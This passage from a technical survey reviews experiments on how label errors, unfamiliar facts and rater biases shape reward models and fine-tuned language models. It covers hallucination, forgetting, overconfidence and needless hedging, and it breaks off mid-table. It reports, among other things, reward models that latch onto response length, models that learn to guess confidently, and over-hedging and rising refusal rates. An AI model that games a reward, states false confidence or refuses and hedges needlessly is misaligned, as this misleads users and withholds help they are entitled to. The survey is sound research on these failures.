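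Wu also measured how random label errors affect a reward model by flipping between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Flipping 10% lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 points, and 30% lowered it by 4.5. The formula for random errors predicts this, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The average gap between the two responses' scores shrank much faster, halving at 16% flipped labels for an 86-million-parameter model and at 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. For pairs with a small gap, the formula predicts halving at 25%.

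Random errors still did some harm, because scores followed response length more closely as the share of flipped labels rose. A reward model trained with half its labels flipped still tended to rank responses by length, even though such labels carry no information about preference. When the labels contain little signal, the model seems to rely on whatever simple feature is available.

Errors did much more damage when they were concentrated in close calls, the pairs with the smallest score gaps. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either these pairs or those with the largest gaps. Flipping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that most of the learning comes from close calls, but this has not been tested. If it is correct, the labels that matter most are the ones on which judges are least reliable,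 since the language models were also easiest to mislead when their first preference was weak.

A developer might not notice any of this. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, then judged the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, but the faulty reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Comparing several training runs with clean ones revealed the problem even when only 10% of labels were flipped, but that requires a set of labels already known to be good.

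## Factual errors

Accurate training data doesn't guarantee an accurate model. One well-known argument holds that correct answers from people can even make a model state more falsehoods:

1. Human writers state facts that the model doesn't know.
2. Training on these facts teaches the model to make claims it can't support.
3. Correct human answers can therefore increase factual errors.

Whether a response adds facts that are new to the student model depends on the information available to the writer, not on whether the writer is a person. A contractor who looks up a minor politician's birthplace will probably add a new fact, but so will GPT-4o when it answers for a 7B student, or any model with a search engine. Only answers that the student generates itself, without looking anything up, avoid adding new facts by design. Comparing human with model responses is therefore a rough proxy for comparing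 unfamiliar with familiar facts.

The second step follows from how SFT works. Suppose a model considers 20 birth years equally likely for some person, and the human answers in its training data always name a year. If the model always names a year, it gives the correct one a probability of 5%, and its loss on that token is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$. If it declines to answer 90% of the time, the correct year gets only 0.5%, and the loss rises to 5.3. Training therefore pushes the model to name a year, even though it will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Memorising this person's birth year would also reduce the loss, but only the habit of naming a year carries over to other people.

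Training on unfamiliar facts may also damage a model's existing knowledge. Examples of declining to answer are the remedy for guessing, but preventing this forgetting requires a way to protect the old knowledge.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline and the measure. "More errors" could mean more than before fine-tuning, or more than after training on other answers to the same prompts. It could also refer to the number of false claims or to the share of claims that are false, which can move in opposite directions when answers change in length.

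### Early evidence from FLAME

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on biographies in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write about 500 people, either from memory or with retrieved documents. On 183 test people, 55.4% of the model's claims were correct with retrieval and 39.1% without it.

They then fine-tuned the model on each set of biographies and tested it without retrieval. After training on the more accurate set, 35.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 37.9% after training on biographies it had written from memory. The same model wrote both sets, so human authorship can't explain the difference. But the gap is only 2.2 points, and both fine-tuned models did worse than the original model did when given a few examples in its prompt.

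Preference training did much more harm. When DPO used the retrieval-based biography as the preferred response and the one from memory as the rejected response, accuracy fell to 23.5% and the model made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 23.7 after SFT on the retrieval-based set. Unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause, because every pair rejected the model's own writing. The same arrangement gave He and colleagues their worst result on benchmarks of general ability. When Lin and colleagues chose both responses from the model's own biographies and preferred the more accurate one, accuracy reached 41.6%.

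A larger experiment compared training Llama-2 70B on volunteers' answers to 3,200 OpenAssistant instructions with training it on its own answers to the same instructions. The model wrote each answer after seeing five similar instructions with the volunteers' answers, so it could imitate their style while relying on its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues also trained a third version on the model's answers to factual instructions and the volunteers' answers to the rest.

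| Responses used for SFT | Correct claims in biographies | Correct and false claims per biography | Correct claims, factual AlpacaEval prompts | Correct claims, FAVA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Model's own | 48.5% | 19.6 and 20.6 | 42.0% | 53.3% |
| Own for factual instructions, volunteers' for others | 49.5% | 19.9 and 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |

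Training on the volunteers' answers added 1.5 correct claims per biography and 6.2 false ones. This fits the argument, but it could also simply mean that the volunteers' answers taught the model to say more. The result reversed slightly on FAVA, a set of knowledge-intensive instructions from several sources. The two versions of the data also differed in size, since the model's version had ten sampled answers per instruction and the volunteers' had one. On general usefulness, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model trained on the human answers to the one trained on its own answers in 51.9% of comparisons.

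### How new facts damage old ones

Lin and colleagues didn't test the model's knowledge, so they could only infer that the harmful facts were unfamiliar. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested a model's knowledge by asking it each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. The questions were simple, with answers from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in.

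They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy peaked at 93% after the first one or two passes over the data, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The same thing happened in two larger models, from the Qwen and Llama families, which ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts.

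This is direct evidence that correct training data can cause errors. But half of the training facts were new to the model, and training continued until it had learned almost all of them. Stopping earlier or training on fewer new facts would probably cause fewer errors.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might learn a general habit of answering whether or not it has learned the answer. New facts might displace old ones because the model has limited room for them. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things. They tested these explanations by teaching the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

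The model learned both kinds completely, but only the realistic names caused much forgetting. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. If limited capacity were the problem, the identifiers should have caused as much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters. With 10,000 facts, forgetting rose steadily with the similarity between the model's representations of the invented places and those of real cities, from 2.1 points for the identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 for increasingly realistic names.

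They explain this by treating the model's knowledge as a table of associations, in which each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$ and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

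where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two places' representations are. With enough such facts, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will forget. The identifiers still had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the most realistic names, yet caused only a fifth as much forgetting.

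Kaplan and colleagues argue that this is evidence against a general habit of answering, because the model answered every training question in both conditions. Their argument is convincing for the forgetting they measured, but they tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it could never answer. The identifiers also look so unlike ordinary names that a habit learned from them might not carry over to normal questions. Both kinds of harm could therefore be real, and these experiments do not test the guessing in the birth-year example.

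Their main remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_1$ is a copy of the model saved after one pass over the known facts. The penalty measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from that copy's. It reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary SFT. Penalising parameter changes instead worked much less well. If the model doesn't need the new facts, developers can train only its attention layers. With only those layers trained, the 1.5B model learned about 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

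The remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset with model-written responses. On known facts, standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy that any version reached, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Standard SFT lost only 2.6 points from the model's starting accuracy, but the result confirms that model-written responses can cause forgetting too. Having a human annotator matters here only if it makes the facts less familiar to the model, and developers can use either remedy without replacing the annotator.

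### Wikipedia's facts and the model's own

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the source of the facts from the way developers filter them. It covers three 7B chat models and three kinds of subject: people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. For each subject, the researchers had a Wikipedia text, which they call gold data, and ten texts that the model being trained had written from memory. They processed all of these in the same way:

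1. A Mistral model split each text into single claims.
2. A filter removed some of the claims.
3. Llama 3 8B Instruct merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, a short refusal replaced the text.

The external filter kept claims that MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, judged to be supported by the subject's Wikipedia article. The internal filter used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a claim was true. The researchers trained each probe on a few hundred separate subjects, with MiniCheck's verdicts as labels, so the internal filter still needed some human-written articles. A random filter served as a control.

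The share of errors in a text tends to vary with its length, so the researchers matched length. For each subject, every version of the data contained as many claims as the filtered version with the fewest. After fine-tuning, they checked the model's claims about new subjects against Wikipedia and measured what share were supported.

| Subject and model | No fine-tuning | Wikipedia, unfiltered | Wikipedia, internal filter | Own text, random filter | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
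|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Mistral | 29.6% | 54.9% | 66.9% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| People, Gemma | 25.5% | 36.2% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| People, Llama 2 | 31.6% | 32.9% | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 64.8% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 37.3% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
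| Medicine, Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 64.1% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Medicine, Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 54.8% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| Medicine, Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

One value is missing because the probe for Llama 2 rejected every Wikipedia claim about people.

Internally filtered text from the model itself gave the best result in all nine rows, on average 25 points above Wikipedia. Replacing the human source accounts for only a small part of that gain. Comparing randomly filtered model text with unfiltered Wikipedia comes closest to showing the effect of the source, because the random filter leaves the model's mistakes in. In that comparison, the model's text won in six of the nine rows, by an average of 5.6 points over all nine. Removing unsupported claims with the external filter added 14.7 points on average, and the model's text then won in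 all nine rows. Choosing claims with the probe instead of Wikipedia added another 4.8 points.

The effect of the source depends on the filter. In the eight rows with results for internally filtered text from both sources, switching from Wikipedia to the model's own text adds about 5 points without filtering for accuracy and about 12 with the internal filter. The source therefore accounts for between a fifth and a half of the total gain, depending on whether one changes the source or the filter first.

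The source effect also varies widely by subject. Without filtering for accuracy, the model's own text did better than Wikipedia by an average of 18.5 points for plots and 5.0 for people, but worse by 6.5 for medical terms. The external filter helped much more consistently, by 13 to 16 points for each kind of subject. So a developer who knows that a model does better on its own text for one set of prompts can't assume the same for another.

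The two rows where fine-tuning on Wikipedia made the model worse support the argument's conclusion most directly. For plots, the share of supported claims fell from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma and from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2, although the training text was correct. Both models also gave shorter answers after fine-tuning, so longer answers don't explain the drop.

Llama 3 wrote the final paragraph in every version, even when the facts came from Wikipedia, so the experiment compares sources of knowledge much more than styles of writing. This makes it a good test of the unfamiliar-knowledge argument, because human phrasing can't explain the results. But it can't show what would happen with answers people wrote themselves.

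Wikipedia may also have had a disadvantage. It supplied one text per subject while the model supplied ten, so the researchers compensated by training on Wikipedia for ten times as many steps. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, forgetting grew as the model memorised new facts, so long training on a smaller set could have made Wikipedia's facts look more harmful than they would be in ordinary SFT. The researchers also kept the first few claims in each Wikipedia text, whereas the external and internal filters kept the highest-scoring claims.

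The internal filter led to more accurate models than the external filter, even though only 64% to 86% of the claims in its training sets had support in Wikipedia, compared with 100% for the external filter. It tended to keep shorter, less detailed claims. For George Washington, it kept the claim that he was taught the classics, while the external filter kept the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. Some of the internal filter's advantage may therefore come from teaching the model to say things that are easier to get right.

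Every fine-tuned version became more accurate but gave less information. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, of which roughly 19 had support. After training on its own internally filtered text, it made 10.5, of which about 8 had support, and it refused 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%. These changes don't explain why it was more accurate than the version trained on Wikipedia, which made a similar number of claims (10.1) and refused a similar share of requests (26.9%). Refusals matter more for the random filter's win on plots, where Mistral refused 66.5% of requests after training on randomly filtered text and 29.5% after training on Wikipedia, so it may have answered only the easier ones.

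The researchers also used MiniCheck to grade the results, and it matched human labels on only 83% of claims. Correct claims that were missing from Wikipedia counted as errors. If anything, this should have helped the models trained on Wikipedia, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

### Preference labels that favour false answers

Preference labels can increase errors without adding new facts, if they favour false responses that are longer or more confident. Human labels may have this effect. Chatbot Arena's users gave less weight to factual errors than GPT-4-Turbo did, and Lee and colleagues noticed invented details more often in summaries from RLHF than from RLAIF. Model labels can also increase errors. Lin and colleagues had their fine-tuned Llama model judge which of its own responses followed instructions better, then trained on these choices with DPO. False claims per biography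 rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct ones rose from 21.1 to 24.6. The biographies also became 22% longer.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested what happens when such labels are corrected. They started from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual or not. Whenever the preferred response was not factual and the rejected one was, they swapped the two. They call the full method F-DPO. It also adds a margin to the usual DPO objective:

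$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the log-probability gap that ordinary DPO widens. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred response is factual and 0 if the two responses have the same mark. With $\lambda = 100$, the model has to widen the gap much further before it stops learning from a pair with $\Delta h = 1$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, such a pair with a gap of 50 would have less than 1% of its maximum influence in ordinary DPO, but more than 99% with the margin.

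The paper gives results for five models, with and without swapping. The table shows what the paper calls the hallucination rate, the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original labels | DPO, swapped labels | F-DPO (swapped labels and margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
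| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Swapping labels while keeping the same prompts and responses lowered the rate for all five models, by 2.2 to 6.2 points. For the four models that got worse after ordinary DPO, swapping brought the rate back to about its starting level or below. So preference pairs that favour the less factual response seem to cause errors. The margin had a larger effect than swapping for every model except Gemma, which suggests that much of F-DPO's success comes from putting more weight on factuality overall.

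The experiment doesn't show whether humans or models made the bad labels, because the original dataset mixes both kinds of judgment and Chaduvula and colleagues don't analyse them separately. They also don't say how many pairs they swapped. They added synthetic pairs by having a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers, so some of the pairs used to train the difference between true and false are much cleaner than ordinary annotation would be.

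GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. Under its labelling instructions, vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers counted as not factual, so swapping may have favoured thorough answers as well as true ones. Human ratings of a sample of outputs correlated with GPT-4o-mini's scores at 0.8, which supports the general ranking but doesn't remove the shared bias.

### How much comes from rare subjects

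If the argument is right, errors should depend heavily on the prompts. A volunteer who answers a question about George Washington will mostly repeat facts the model has already learned, while an equally careful answer about a little-known actor will contain several new ones. An apparent effect of human writers could then come from prompts about rare subjects.

Some results fit this explanation. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* sorted the subjects in its test set by how often their names appear in a large collection of web text. For biographies from Mistral trained on its own text, the internal filter beat the external one by 19.0 points for the rarest quarter of people and by 6.5 points for the most common quarter. The pattern was less clear for plots and medical terms. Because the paper sorted the test subjects rather than the subjects of the training prompts, the analysis shows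 where errors occur but not which prompts cause them.

Facts that a model only partly knows also seem to be the most fragile. Kaplan and colleagues tracked questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly with some example prompts but not with others. After training on unknown facts, its accuracy on these questions fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%. Its accuracy on facts it knew well fell 13 points from the level before fine-tuning. Rare subjects probably have more of these partly known facts, so accuracy on them may fall further even when the training data never mention them.

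Scientific fine-tuning is another possible source of unfamiliar facts. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared science-tuned models with their base models on 2,500 scientific concepts. As a group, the science-tuned models were less accurate, but the pairs differed. The 70B version of SciTulu scored almost the same as its base, Tulu 2, on the accuracy of its claims (0.655 against 0.656 out of 1), but much lower on citing real publications (0.177 against 0.300). In every pair, the science-tuned model had the lower citation score. A paper's title is a rare and specific fact, so a model may learn to write convincing references more easily than it learns which papers exist. The models also differ in the prompts and responses they learned from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the scientific text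 from the effect of its subjects.

Changing the training prompts can matter about as much as changing the source of the text. Mistral scored 76.6% on biographies after training on its own internally filtered text about people, 68.6% after training on similar text about plots, and 56.8% after training on similar text about medical terms. The 19.8-point gap between people and medical terms is close to the 21.7-point gap between the model's own text and Wikipedia on the same people. But the training sets also differed in size, with 7,207 people and only 500 medical terms, and the researchers didn't match text length across subjects. The refusal rate varied too, from 44.5% after training on plots to 3.1% after training on medical terms.

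The choice of test prompts can have an even larger effect. Before any preference training, Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, of 42.4% on Chaduvula and colleagues' test prompts and 1.7% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Part of the difference does not reflect factual errors, because Chaduvula and colleagues' test set includes requests for help with illegal acts, and the judge gave compliant answers a factuality score of 1 out of 10 even when the problem was the advice rather than a false statement.

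A crossed design would best separate the effects of annotators and prompts, using human answers and the model's own answers for both common and rare subjects. If unfamiliar facts are the problem, human answers about common subjects should add few errors, and those about rare subjects many more. If the problem is the length or style of human answers, the increase should be similar for both. If prompts about rare subjects themselves encourage guessing, models trained on them should make more errors even when they learn only from their own answers.

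Lin and colleagues come closest to testing this with ordinary instructions. When they trained the model on its own answers to factual instructions and the volunteers' answers to the rest, 49.5% of its claims in biographies were correct. When they mixed both kinds of answer for every instruction, accuracy fell slightly to 48.4%, and the judge preferred the model to the one trained on the volunteers' answers 47.6% of the time, down from 51.2%. So it may be better to choose a source for each kind of prompt than to use the same blend for all of them. But they divided prompts only by whether they needed facts, not by how well the model knew those facts.

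## Hedging and admitting limits

When an assistant doesn't know something, it can qualify its answer, leave out the specifics or decline to answer. It can also do any of these when it does know. The table gives four answers to the question "What is the capital of Palau?" (The capital is Ngerulmud.)

| Kind of answer | Example | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted uncertainty | "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure." | The model often gets such questions wrong |
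| Needless qualification | "It may be Ngerulmud, although sources can differ." | The model almost always gets such questions right |
| Vagueness | "The capital is on one of Palau's islands." | The answer is true but too unspecific to help |
| Abstention | "I don't know the capital of Palau." | The model gives no answer |

The first two answers could have the same wording and differ only in how often the model is right, so a researcher who counts phrases such as "I think" can't tell warranted hedging from needless hedging without also checking whether the answers are correct. Counting phrases also misses vagueness, because a vague answer can sound completely sure.

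If a model states its confidence as a number, researchers can compare that number with its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence. ECE alone can't distinguish overconfidence from overhedging, because a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 30 points, the same as a model that always states 60% and is right 90% of the time.

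### InstructGPT and the instruction to reward humility

In an early attempt to explain overhedging, Ouyang and colleagues suspected in 2022 that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. When they asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors and possible outcomes. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. The labelers may have ranked hedged answers higher, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same. If so, the hedging came more from the researchers' guidelines than from the labelers' own taste.

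Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They picked the pumpkin example to illustrate a fault, didn't measure how common the fault was, and trained no comparison model on labels collected without the instruction. The guidelines also changed during the project. For the final evaluations, the researchers told labelers that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear".

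Another of their examples suggests that the prompts may have contributed. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, described the theories of unnamed experts, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the model's acceptance of false premises to a lack of such prompts in the training data. But the answer also hedges about the reasons for eating socks when it should reject the practice. With few false-premise prompts, labelers had few chances to reward answers that rejected the premise. The researchers think that adversarial data collection, in which people search for inputs that the model handles badly, could greatly reduce both overhedging and the acceptance of false premises. This method changes the prompts, although their explanation of overhedging concerns the instructions.

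The prompt also affects whether a model abstains at test time. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions likely to lead models to repeat falsehoods, and told them to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. With this instruction, InstructGPT tended to give an uninformative answer rather than a false one, and was better at this than GPT-3.

### Whether raters penalise uncertainty

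Later evidence suggests that without such an instruction, human judgments push models the other way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). They also used a reward model from OpenAssistant, trained on these datasets, to score different openings, such as "I think it's", as replies to questions about capital cities.

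| Wording | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |
| Certain | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Plain | – | – | 4.03 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Expressions of uncertainty were 12% more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones, and expressions of certainty were 8% more common. When the two texts in a pair differed in wording, annotators chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than certain ones.

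These differences are small, and the texts differed in more than their wording. In another part of the study, the researchers asked nine models multiple-choice questions and, for most answers, prompted them to say how confident they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty 32%. If the preference data are similar, annotators who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often. Some of the labels may not be human, since one of the four datasets is named "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise".

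Accuracy doesn't confound the reward model's scores, because the questions stayed the same while the wording changed. But the 5.89-point penalty for uncertain wording is surprisingly large. Under the usual formula for reward models, it implies a 99.7% chance that plain wording is preferred, a far stronger preference than any in the labels. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern, or the very short test responses may have been too unlike its training data to score reliably.

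Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. This seems to contradict the account of InstructGPT, but the prompts were different. The pumpkin question was open-ended and didn't ask how sure the model was, while Zhou's test used exam questions and mostly asked for a level of certainty. A model could easily hedge too much on one kind of prompt and too little on the other. OpenAI may also have changed its data or instructions between the two models.

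The distinction matters to users because they treat a plain answer as a confident one. In one experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers and on answers worded with certainty about 90% of the time. When the wording was uncertain, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Other groups played 50 rounds with feedback, in which five early answers were misleading, either confident but wrong or hesitant but right. False confidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging, with people making the right decision in 86% of the later, well-calibrated rounds after confident wrong answers and 98% after hesitant right ones.

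### Assertiveness and disclaimers

A more direct way to test raters is to deliberately vary the tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and another to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the outputs, while a separate group marked errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed.

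The cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than outputs with no special instruction, but the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers therefore judged accuracy partly by tone. Hosking and colleagues attribute the lower error count to length, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

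This is stronger evidence of bias than word counts in existing datasets, but the low quality ratings are harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic, which could make any answer worse. The instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. They left refusals out of their main comparison of error judgments, but the increase suggests it may be hard to make a model more tentative without making it refuse more often.

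In the more recent *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 rated responses from PRISM, in which 1,396 people each rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. The models date from 2023. The researchers counted several kinds of phrases in each response and estimated how each kind was associated with the rating, controlling for the response's length, its other measured features and the model that wrote it.

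Ratings were 2.14 points lower out of 100 for each standard deviation increase in refusal or disclaimer language, such as "as an AI" or "I do not have personal opinions". Chatbot Arena's users also disliked responses that admitted limits. Caution phrases, such as "it is important to note" or "consult a", made almost no difference (0.05 points), so people didn't seem to mind a caveat attached to an answer.

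Most of the caution phrases concern safety, so the second result doesn't show how people react to "I think" or "probably". Phrases about differing viewpoints, such as "depends on" and "subjective", are a little closer to needless qualification. When people later compared two responses from the same model, these phrases also had almost no association with ratings (0.01 points), while refusal language still lowered ratings by 0.81 points.

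### Confidence scores in reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence more completely. They compared two versions of each response from RewardBench, identical except for an added line with a random confidence score, which was high (7 to 10) in one and low (0 to 3) in the other. The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the original response was good or bad. Neither the prompt nor the quality of the answer can explain this difference.

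Leng and colleagues asked models before and after preference training to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models gave a range of ratings, while models trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones. The researchers point out that preference datasets generally contain neither prompts that ask for a confidence score nor responses that give one. A reward model trained on such data sees no examples where a low score is appropriate, so it may apply a general association between sounding sure and being good. The researchers don't trace the bias to people or to model judges.

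Numeric confidence ratings also differ from ordinary hedges. A user who reads "Confidence: 2" at the end of an essay may take it as a judgment of the essay's quality. A reward model that penalises this line might not penalise a hedge such as "historians disagree about the date".

### When models write the responses

The evidence so far concerns how judges react to hedging, not whether people and models hedge differently when they write. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave 156 people and three models, including GPT-4o, the same 208 scenarios, so differences in the prompts can't explain the results. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on their performance or creative work, such as a poem or a presentation. The writer sees how much the person replying liked it, from 0 to 3 hearts, and in most cases whether that person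 wants to be informative, kind or both.

People and models both gave more compliments as the number of hearts rose. People also used fewer hedges, indirect phrases and other distancing devices when the performance was good, but the models kept using more of them. Zhao and Hawkins count these devices together, so their result doesn't show how much hedging alone differed. Since the scenario states exactly what the speaker thinks, any hedge must express politeness rather than real uncertainty about that opinion. An assistant fine-tuned on such answers might learn to qualify praise without reason.

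A separate group of 156 human judges preferred the models' responses to the human ones in 66% of comparisons. The mix of politeness strategies didn't differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses, so the judges may have tolerated the distancing and liked the models' answers for other reasons. This would fit the finding by Chen and colleagues that people ignore caution phrases.

In a multiple-choice version of the same study, people who had to be informative about a poor performance often chose "It was bad". Models sometimes chose softer answers, which commit the speaker to less. "It wasn't terrible" expresses no uncertainty, but it is vague about how bad the performance was.

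It is less clear whether judges reward vagueness. In PRISM, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and only 7% asked for a shorter one. The first group includes people who called an answer vague, generic or superficial, but Chen and colleagues don't count them separately from those who found it too short. Their keyword rules also miss most indirect requests. Unlike people, the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested preferred concreteness to flexibility. Model judges may therefore tolerate vagueness less than people do, although a response can be flexible without being vague.

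### Uncertain and unanswerable prompts

The difficulty of the prompts could produce a penalty for hedging even if annotators had no bias. Suppose an annotator checks every fact and compares a plain answer with a hedged version. They prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. If the model answering the prompts is right on 80% of them, plain wording wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will then learn a penalty for hedging of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points. On harder prompts, where only 30% of the answers are right, the reward model would learn a bonus of 0.85 points from the same annotator's labels.

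Unanswerable questions should have an even stronger effect, because the best response to them is to abstain or to reject the question. A dataset without such questions contains few cases in which abstaining should be preferred. The ratings in PRISM depend somewhat on the prompt, as the penalty for refusal and disclaimer language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. People may find it more reasonable for an assistant to withhold an opinion on such topics than an ordinary answer. By contrast, Hosking and colleagues used tasks such as writing product descriptions, which give the writer little reason to sound unsure. Raters who marked down a hesitant product description might have welcomed the same tone in an answer about an unsettled medical question.

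None of these studies crosses annotators with prompts, so they can't show how much of the difference in hedging comes from each. To separate the two, people and a model would need to label the same pairs, once for questions with clear answers and once for uncertain or unanswerable ones. Repeating this with and without an instruction to reward humility would also test the explanation for InstructGPT's overhedging. The full design would require eight sets of labels and at least eight trained models. Researchers would need to report hedging separately for right and wrong answers, since a model that hedges more on everything hasn't learned when to hedge.

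Leng and colleagues come closest, although they varied the reward model and not the annotator. They fine-tuned a reward model on responses with random confidence scores $h$ (high) and $l$ (low), using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\big)$$

This method trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses ($y_w$) and low confidence on rejected ones ($y_l$). It needs no new labels, but it treats every rejected response as wrong. If a correct response was rejected for its tone, the model would still learn to favour low confidence on it.

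They then ran PPO with three combinations of prompts and reward model:

| Prompts for PPO | Original reward model | Adjusted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Tested | Not tested |
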